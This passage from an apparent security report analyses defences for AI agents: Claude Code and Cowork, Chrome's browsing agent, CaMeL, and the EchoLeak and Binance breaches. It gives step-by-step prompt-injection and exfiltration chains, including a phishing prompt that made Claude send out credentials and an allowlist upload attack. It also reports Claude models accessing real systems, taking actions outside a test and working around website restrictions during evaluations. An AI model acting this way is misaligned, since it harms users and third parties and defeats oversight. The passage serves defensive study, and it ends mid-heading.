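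That decline is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even at the start. The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

The published counts also show that a human approver would have added little to the classifier. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and testers had refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Anthropic originally relied on approval in Claude Code because developers have the expertise to judge commands. This experiment suggests that expertise is not enough, so the reasoning behind Cowork's fixed boundary seems to apply to developers too.

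Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

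### A hundred attempts at prompt injection

On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker who could make 100 attempts and adjust each one succeeded about fifty times as often as an attacker with a single attempt. If every attempt had exactly a 0.1% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The reported 5–6% is lower, but rounding could explain the gap. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and at that rate, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed about 5.4% of the time. Or some of the benchmark's scenarios may resist nearly every attack, so repeated attempts on them would add little. But an attacker who adapts after each failure should succeed more often. The two published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

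Anthropic reports better results from later tests, in which none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. However, even without auto mode's protections, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

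### Attacks before consent and through the user

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them let an attacker run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer would download a project to review a proposed change. The project contained a settings file with a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, and so ran the attacker's command.

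The failure was in the environment layer, and no improvement to the model would have prevented it. The program had a trust boundary but processed untrusted material before carrying out the check. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. Anthropic also advises other builders to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet. The protection still depends on the user's answer, and a developer who accepts every prompt will probably accept this one.

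In February 2026 a member of Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt contained routine set-up steps mixed with instructions to read the file containing the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

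The 0.1% benchmark rate does not apply to an attack like this. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions the user did not intend, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Those defences therefore do not work against all three sources of risk. A rule that blocks the outgoing request does, as does one that keeps the agent from reaching the credentials file.

Claude Code's sandbox might not have stopped the theft. It lets the agent read files by default, so protection would have depended on the network rule. But the sandbox lets the user approve new destinations, and an employee who has already agreed to run the prompt may well approve the address too. A company that wants protection from this attack needs a network rule that its employees cannot waive.

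By August Anthropic had added a category of actions that auto mode's classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This would make the phishing attack harder, but the classifier still has to recognise what the command does.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. Staff then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

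### Files sent out through an approved address

Cowork's network rules originally worked as an allowlist, a list of destinations to which the virtual machine could connect. The list had to include api.anthropic.com, the address through which Cowork reaches the Claude model. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could use it to steal files:

1. The attacker gets a malicious file into a folder that the user has shared with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's services.
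2. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions and opens other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads those files through Anthropic's Files API, a storage service at the same address, using the attacker's key.
4. The network proxy checks the destination, finds it on the allowlist and lets the upload through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The virtual machine confined Claude to the shared folder and the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule itself was wrong. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations but now regards each entry as a grant of capability. Approving an address also approves everything that anyone can do there, including uploading to a stranger's account.

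Authentication did not help either, because the attacker's key was genuine. The upload service correctly identified the key's owner and put the files in that person's account. The system did not check that the account belonged to the person using Cowork.

Anthropic fixed this by giving each virtual machine its own session token and adding a proxy inside the machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's address. The proxy forwards only requests that carry that token, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check must happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

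The token has narrower access than the user's credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it separately. But the fix covers only one address. If an administrator adds a file-sharing site to the allowlist, an attacker could try the same method with an account there, and a team would need another check for it.

The proxy's position inside the virtual machine may also be a weakness. If the agent gains full control of the machine, Anthropic expects only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms to keep working, the two that operate outside the machine's kernel. The proxy would probably not be one of them. Microsoft avoids this problem by putting its credential proxy outside the machine.

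Claude Code's web version uses a proxy, much like Microsoft's, to allow the agent only some of what it could do at an address. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy Anthropic describes checks the operation, including which branch it changes, before adding the real GitHub token. The agent gets permission for that operation on that branch instead of everything GitHub offers, but somebody has to write and maintain such a proxy for each service.

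Anthropic draws a wider lesson from the upload attack: standard components such as gVisor and the virtual-machine software held, while the proxy the company had written itself failed. That is a good reason to use mature software wherever it exists. Custom parts are still needed, because a standard component has no way to match Anthropic accounts to Cowork users, and the fix is another custom proxy.

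Outside scrutiny can partly make up for a new component's lack of a track record. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that others can inspect it. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post named after Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) complains that few sandbox makers document their products well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic for doing so.

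### Isolation also keeps out security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what happened inside it. The virtual machine that limits what the agent can reach also blocks the EDR software from reaching in. The software detects Cowork only as a single closed process and cannot inspect the files and commands inside.

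Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. An upload can finish long before anyone reads the log, and the log may not look suspicious, as with the procurement agent. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before it reaches the model, even though this slows the agent down.

A company could run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained control of the machine might disable it. Monitoring from outside is harder to tamper with but captures only what crosses the machine's boundary, such as network traffic and changes to shared folders. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, giving up some isolation partly because the servers were hard to audit inside it.

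### Taking evaluations off the internet

Anthropic also has to contain models while it tests them, sometimes with their usual safeguards turned off. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

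Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to verify the set-up before every evaluation.

Another change was to the wording of prompts, which should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the models had been falsely told they were offline, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

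In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Checking the configuration would not have prevented this, because the institute had given the access deliberately. It no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

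In October Anthropic extended the restriction beyond cybersecurity. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

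An egress rule this broad is easy to check and does not require anyone to predict which websites a model might misuse. But it makes the tests less realistic, because customers' agents use the live web, and copies of websites may not reproduce the obstacles that led Claude to break the rules. It also does not cover every case that Anthropic disclosed, since Southern reports that some of the behaviour occurred in the company's everyday use of Claude, outside evaluations.

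## Chrome's browsing agent: fixed rules and a second model

Anthropic could take its evaluations off the web, but a browsing agent is useless without it. Google's agent in Chrome, called auto browse, opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, often on sites where the user is already signed in. Google is still extending it to more people. In October 2026 paying subscribers in India got it on desktop and Android, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

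Google designed the agent's defences around one main threat, prompt injection hidden in web pages. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the injected instructions may be on a malicious site, in an advert on a legitimate site, or in a customer's review. The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each action, must read these pages, so it is always exposed. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that make it favour the user's instructions over text on a page. The other layers limit the damage when the planner follows injected instructions anyway.

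### A T-shirt and a hostile review

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a blue T-shirt for under $30 at a particular shop and put it in the cart. The user is signed in, so the agent can open an account page that shows their address and phone number. One review of a shirt misleads the planner by claiming that AI shoppers must copy these details into a form at deals.example to unlock a discount.

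Browsers already enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, one web address) from reading or changing a page from another. An agent that can read one site and type into another can carry data between them despite this policy. Chrome's design therefore keeps two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may only read and one of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function, which never receives web content, determines which origins are relevant to the task. The planner cannot add an origin unless the gating function approves it.

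The list of sites where the agent may click and type includes the shop but not deals.example. The gate compares this new site with the user's request and should refuse to allow it. The planner might also send the phone number out inside a link, but a fixed rule allows links written by the model only if they point to known, public addresses.

The injection detector, a classifier, checks each page while the planner is working. If it labels content as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the model, it blocks actions based on that content. It would probably catch a review this crude, but Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything.

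Next, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the planner proposes. Typing a phone number into a discount form does not help put a T-shirt in the cart, so the critic should veto it. The critic then sends the reason to the planner, which can try something else or, after repeated failures, hand control back to the user.

The last layer is user confirmation. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before consequential actions such as purchases and messages, but a model may have to recognise which actions are consequential. In Google's T-shirt example, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to finish the purchase.

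| Layer | What makes the decision | Can the review influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site limits | A gate without web content chooses the sites and the browser enforces the choice | Only through the planner's proposals |
| Rule on links | Ordinary code | No |
| Injection detector | A classifier that reads the page | Yes |
| Critic | A model without the page | Only through the planner's proposals |
| Confirmation | Code or a model decides when to ask, and the user answers | Yes, if it misleads the user |

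Authentication is separate from these defences. Chrome handles saved passwords, and the model has no direct access to them. But as with the email assistant, a valid login does not show who wanted the action, so authorisation depends on the site limits and the critic.

### What the critic can no longer judge

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, presumably including its type and the site involved. If the critic read the page, the text that misled the planner might mislead it too. Anthropic's auto mode withholds tool output from its classifier for the same reason.

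This isolation is most useful when an attack stays within the permitted sites. Suppose the review contains an instruction to post the customer's address as a public question on the shop's own product page. The site limits allow that, because the agent is already allowed to type there. The critic can still reject the post because the user never asked to post anything.

But the critic cannot check whether an action makes sense given what is on the page. If the reviewer falsely claims that the $20 shirt has been recalled and recommends a $29 one from their own brand, the agent may add the more expensive shirt. This matches the user's request, and only someone who read the page could know that the reason was false. A button labelled "Continue" that starts a subscription poses the same problem. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job, since it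 only approves or rejects actions. That argument is reasonable for stolen data but weak for manipulated choices, which the user has to notice before paying.

The isolation is also incomplete. Parker says the web cannot poison the critic directly, but the planner, which proposes the action, has read the review. If the metadata includes text the planner proposes to type, an attacker could try to get the planner to include a message for the critic. Google could limit the metadata to a few fixed fields, but the critic would then have even less information for judging the action.

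### CaMeL: planning before reading

Parker names two inspirations for the critic. The first is the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), where a privileged model receives the user's request and controls the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted material. The second is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

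CaMeL fixes a flaw in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will then send them the document while still following its plan.

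Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles such a request:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. The model has not read the notes at this point.
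2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the quarantined model to read the notes and stores the answers without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its label, so an address taken from the notes is as untrusted as the notes themselves.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values and their labels. It might allow email to known contacts but require the user's approval for any other address.

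If the notes contain an instruction to forward every file, it has no effect because the program has no such step. A substituted address is labelled untrusted, so the policy blocks it or refers it to the user.

For the T-shirt task, CaMeL would write its program before reading any review, so no review could add a visit to deals.example. Chrome's planner reads the page first and then proposes an action. Chrome has borrowed the idea of a trusted model that never reads untrusted text, but not CaMeL's fixed plan or labels. CaMeL's results therefore don't show how well Chrome resists attacks.

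A practical reason not to copy CaMeL fully is that planning without looking at the screen is much harder on websites, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found when they adapted it in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Plans for an earlier benchmark of simple tools needed about five tool calls on average, while their plans for operating a computer needed 41, with about 40 branches for situations such as an unexpected cookie notice. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

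An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing cookie notices. They left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a given position on a screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

### CaMeL's results, then and now

That earlier benchmark is AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking and plants injections in the data it reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. Only two attacks succeeded, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains why neither is strong evidence against the design. In one, the agent made a payment as instructed in a document, which CaMeL's creators had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews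 word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) said CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests support the claim about attacks but not the one about performance. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested several defences with newer models, while *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each introduced a new defence and compared it with CaMeL.

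| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, using GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 52.6% | 77.2% with no defence |
| SecureClaw | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| Kairos | 0.4% | 40.4% | 87.0% with no defence |

These tests used different models and set-ups, so the rows are not directly comparable. Researchers with a rival defence also have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Still, CaMeL greatly reduced the amount of useful work completed in all three tests. In its own test, Kairos let through 1.3% of attacks and completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks. Many owners would probably accept that trade-off for a low-risk agent.

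CaMeL's results depend heavily on its policies. In the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. In another case, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file contained. A security figure from one setting is therefore weak evidence about a completion figure from another.

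One of several extensions to CaMeL, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, this system rejects a plan that lacks the approval step, whereas CaMeL would detect the omission only after running most of the plan.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work. One agent put a summary of untrusted records into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the records to an attacker. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and data separately. Agents completed fewer tasks with this separation, but the loss was generally smaller with stronger models.

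Another drawback of CaMeL is its heavy token use. In a November test on small models, it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. *CapLite* (2026), which reports the test, presents a simpler design that used 17,100 tokens per task and let no attacks through.

A CaMeL program can also leak some information even when it obeys all its policies. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits.

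### Shared blind spots, tired users and blocked sites

Google built both the critic and the planner with Gemini models, so they may misread a user's request in the same way. As calculated earlier, a second check helps much less when it tends to miss what the first one misses. Willison's objection to filters with a 95% catch rate also applies to any use of one AI to guard another.

Google's best reply is that the critic and the planner read different material, so a sentence in a review cannot fool both directly, even if they have identical weaknesses. This separation may matter more than using models from different companies. Foerster and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 check what another model reported from a screen. An attacker who altered the pixels of an advert got past both checks, even in a strict configuration that often raised false alarms.

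The reply applies less well to the site limits. Parker describes the check on new sites as a variant of the critic, so if the critic treats "find me a good deal" as permission to visit a discount site, the check may well do the same. The site limit and the critic's veto would then fail together, even though the browser enforces the list of sites in code.

Confirmations depend on the user's attention, which was unreliable even among the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment. Google's agent asks only at sensitive steps, which should help. Tallam and Miller recommend a similar approach for CaMeL, with no prompt for low-risk reading, a light one for changes within the user's own files, and stronger approval for anything irreversible. Google also lists the agent's actions in a work log that the user can follow, but someone who has delegated their shopping is unlikely to read it, so the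 log is probably more useful after something has gone wrong.

Strict site limits can also hinder legitimate tasks. The gate's decision is easy when the user names one shop. But finding the cheapest blue T-shirt anywhere requires the agent to visit unfamiliar shops, and the gate must tell legitimate shops from fraudulent ones without reading their pages. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, a GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with any of the tested defences than with none. Chrome was not tested.

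Parker admits that the balance is hard to get right before seeing how people use the agent. Google therefore started with a simpler version that keeps only the list of sites where the agent may act, and planned to adjust the gate later. This avoids some unnecessary refusals but postpones the limits on what the agent can read.

### What outsiders have found

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. Chrome with Gemini read embedded frames from other sites, though it needed the user's permission to read other tabs. Google's full design would hide frames from sites that are not on either list. Chrome may have read them because its first version is simpler than the full design.

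An attacker could exploit this access by embedding a sensitive page in a malicious one, then using prompt injection to make the agent copy the contents into a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. On Chrome they showed only that the preconditions existed, so an injection would still have to get past Google's other defences. They also found it unclear how Google decides that a site is relevant to a task, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

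Google acknowledged the report. In a University of Washington article, Roesner called the exchanges with Google's staff "really good", but Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

Tests of other browsers suggest that Google is right to want fixed limits. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits mainly advises developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested BrowserOS, a browser whose instructions warn its agent about prompt injection. For 21 of 50 combinations of website types, data still crossed between sites in more than 80% of the tests.

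Two other reports about Chrome involve malicious extensions, small programs that users add to the browser. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that an extension could take over the Gemini panel, capture screenshots of tabs and display a phishing message. According to SecurityWeek, the company reported the flaw in October 2025 and Google fixed it in Chrome 143. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes BragJack, a September 2026 demonstration that extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome and several other browsers.

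Attacks by extensions don't need a hostile web page, so they fall outside the threat that shaped Google's design. The critic and the site limits are reliable only if the browser itself is secure. In *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google points companies to separate controls over what extensions may do. Home users have to decide for themselves which extensions to trust.

Google also tests the agent by generating malicious sites and measuring how often their attacks succeed. Engineers use that rate to judge each change to the defences. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the figure, so outsiders cannot compare Chrome's layers with Anthropic's or tell how much protection the critic adds.

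Google pays up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) lists three kinds of qualifying attack: harmful actions without confirmation, data theft that the user had no real chance to approve or refuse, and attacks that bypass a defence that should have stopped them. An attack that persuades a tired user to click "approve" may not qualify, even though the user loses just as much.

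## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Binance: attacks that crossed several layers

Most of the attacks on browsing agents took place in tests. Attacks on systems in everyday use are harder to study because the companies involved hold most of the evidence. Two recent cases, however, are documented well enough to follow layer by layer. One is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Researchers found it before any known criminal did. The other is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

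### Working backwards from an incident

Teams mostly use threat frameworks for planning, but investigators can also use one after an attack:

1. Put the attacker's steps in order and note who reported each one.
2. Give each step a category from ATLAS or an OWASP list.
3. Write down which control the attacker met at that step and what it did.
4. Name a control that would have stopped the step, and check whether the team could have known at the time that it needed one.

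The categories make the findings useful to teams working on other products. Only Microsoft can fix a flaw in Copilot's links, but any team building an assistant can check its own product for exfiltration through links the model writes. Assigning categories takes judgement because one step in an attack often fits several.

Comparing the controls shows how to repair the system. If the attacker's path had no controls, the team should add a layer. If one weakness defeated several controls, the team has to address that weakness, because another layer that shares it would also fail.

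### EchoLeak: an email that could send out company data

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the company's messages and files and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Those passages may include an email from a stranger. In outline, the attack worked like this:

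1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model.
2. Copilot later retrieves the email together with private material.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image link with private data in its address.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, so nobody has to click.
5. An approved Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

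*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, identifies three defences that the attack bypassed. One was Microsoft's injection classifier, which screened incoming text but did not flag the email's wording as an attack.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from the model's answers. This control did not depend on a model's judgement, but it recognised only some ways of writing a link. The last defence was a content security policy, a list of sites from which a web page may load material. The list included a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses on request. Anthropic had a similar problem with an approved address in Claude Cowork.

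| Step | Category | Control present | Control missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email enters the material Copilot searches | ATLAS: initial access | Injection classifier | A way to keep strangers' mail apart from private files* |
| The model follows the email's instructions | OWASP: prompt injection | Training to resist injection* | None that would be reliable* |
| Copilot collects private data | ATLAS: collection | The employee's own access limits* | Narrower access while the model reads a stranger's text* |
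| The answer includes a link that carries the data | ATLAS: exfiltration | Removal of outside links | A rule covering every form of link* |
| The browser sends the data through an approved service | ATLAS: exfiltration | List of approved sites | A limit on what the approved service will fetch* |

An asterisk marks an entry that is an inference from the published accounts. The category labels are all inferences too.

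Authentication made no difference here. The attacker never signed in, and Copilot was working for an employee who had.

### What Microsoft fixed and whether anyone lost data

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both records, the attack required no account and no action by the victim.

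Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw without customers having to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes Microsoft's description of the problem, "AI command injection", which does not identify the defence that Microsoft changed. Microsoft may have put a new barrier between strangers' emails and private files, or it may only have closed the path that Aim Labs found.

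Microsoft knows of no attack on a customer. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. This is probably true, since Aim Labs kept the flaw private until the patch was ready, but customers could not easily check. A Microsoft service made the final request to the attacker's server, so a customer's own monitoring might have recorded only ordinary traffic to Microsoft.

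ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, was even harder for monitoring to detect. Hidden text in an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and send data from it to an attacker's web address. The agent made that request from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the employer's security logs. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

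### Three defences that an attacker can solve one at a time

Copilot's three defences failed for different reasons. The classifier misclassified some wording, the link filter did not recognise a format, and the list of approved sites included a service that could forward requests. By the earlier arithmetic, if each defence independently missed 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three (0.1³).

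That figure assumes an attacker has to beat all three defences at once and learns nothing from a failure. An attacker who can tell which defence blocked an attempt can work on them one at a time. With a 10% chance per attempt, it takes about ten attempts to find wording that passes the classifier. The attacker keeps that wording and spends about ten more attempts on the link filter, then ten on the list of sites, for a total of about 30 instead of 1,000. Real attempts are less regular than this, but anyone who subscribes to Copilot can experiment on their own account, where failures have few consequences and don't alert a victim.

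Layers that fail independently therefore give less protection against a patient attacker than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Microsoft could make such attacks harder by hiding which defence blocked a request or suspending accounts that trigger many blocks.

A control at the collection step would have helped more. If Copilot's privileges had dropped to those of the email's sender, as in the rule David C reports, it could not have opened private files while the email was in its input, and would have had no private data to send. But the rule would also make Copilot much less useful, because an employee could no longer ask it to answer a customer's email using the company's internal price list, which is the kind of task people buy it for.

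### Would a framework have exposed Copilot's gap?

A fair test uses only what Microsoft could have known before January 2025. By then OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a closer warning from February 2024, when a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The data would leave only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

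On the day Aim Labs published its findings, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

A framework would therefore have easily exposed this category of attack, and Microsoft's engineers evidently knew about it, since they had built defences against both injection and exfiltration. But no general catalogue could have shown them that one approved service would forward requests. To find that, someone has to list everything each approved site can do, as part of the product's own threat model.

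The need to check that service is easier to see in hindsight. The engineers had to consider every approved site and every way of writing a link, and outsiders don't know how many similar holes they closed before anyone else found them.

A fairer question is what Microsoft learned from the 2024 flaw. A team that classified it only as exfiltration would fix the links, but might not ask why a stranger's email could start a search of the inbox at all, which is a collection problem. Microsoft may have considered this and decided that a stricter limit would make Copilot less useful than it was willing to accept.

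### Binance: from a job interview to the wallets

The evidence about the Binance theft varies in quality. Anyone can inspect the transfers, because they are recorded on public blockchains, but the account of how the thieves got in comes from Binance's own initial report of 3 November 2026. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has since hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures.

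The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a hacking group linked to North Korea, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026). North Korea denies it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) give the fullest versions of Binance's account. Binance calls the three employees involved Engineers A, B and C.

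In June, Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallet systems, was looking for an AI coding tool. They clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues on the wallet team.

In September, someone posing as a project director approached Engineer B through a genuine job site, where B's profile mentioned Binance. B had an interview with a supposed HR representative and another with the supposed chief executive of an invented company. B then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained new malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

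On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of Engineers A and C. On A's computer, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of running software.

On 29 October, the attackers logged on to C's computer, deployed a container with credentials stolen from A, and ran a script that started the theft. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) sent 233.46 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers. Transfers of other currencies followed.

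Binance's preliminary findings point to unauthorised access to its wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers from its wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys if they could get the service to sign transfers for them.

The attackers also used the service to gain more lasting, though partial, control of a Binance hot wallet. Through EIP-7702, a feature of the Ethereum blockchain, they delegated some of the wallet's rights to their own smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain.

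Binance responded after an internal alert about large transfers. It suspended withdrawals, but this could not stop every transfer, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The likely reason is that the attackers' contract could act on the blockchain without going through Binance's withdrawal system. Staff had to develop new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen. Binance promised to cover all customers' losses.

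| Step | Category | Control present | Control missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered download in June | ATLAS: reconnaissance | Detection, new computer, new credentials | Extra protection for colleagues whose names had leaked* |
| Malware from the sham interview | ATLAS: initial access | Security software on the computer | Limits on what a work computer may run* |
| AI tool used to take over two computers | OWASP: tool misuse, or identity and privilege abuse | Access controls, details unpublished* | A limit on which computers the tool could affect for Engineer B* |
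| Token found on A's computer | ATLAS: credential access | Security software on the computer* | A token that works only with a separate hardware key* |
| Container deployed and transfers signed | OWASP: identity and privilege abuse | Deployment permission, protected wallet keys* | Approval from outside the wallet team for unusual requests* |
| Funds moved for nearly four hours | ATLAS: impact | Alert, suspended withdrawals, frozen funds | An automatic limit on signing, and a rehearsed way to revoke delegations* |

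The asterisks and category labels mean the same as in the Copilot table. The entries under missing controls are less certain here, because Binance may have had versions of some of these controls that failed.

### Was the AI tool the only novelty?

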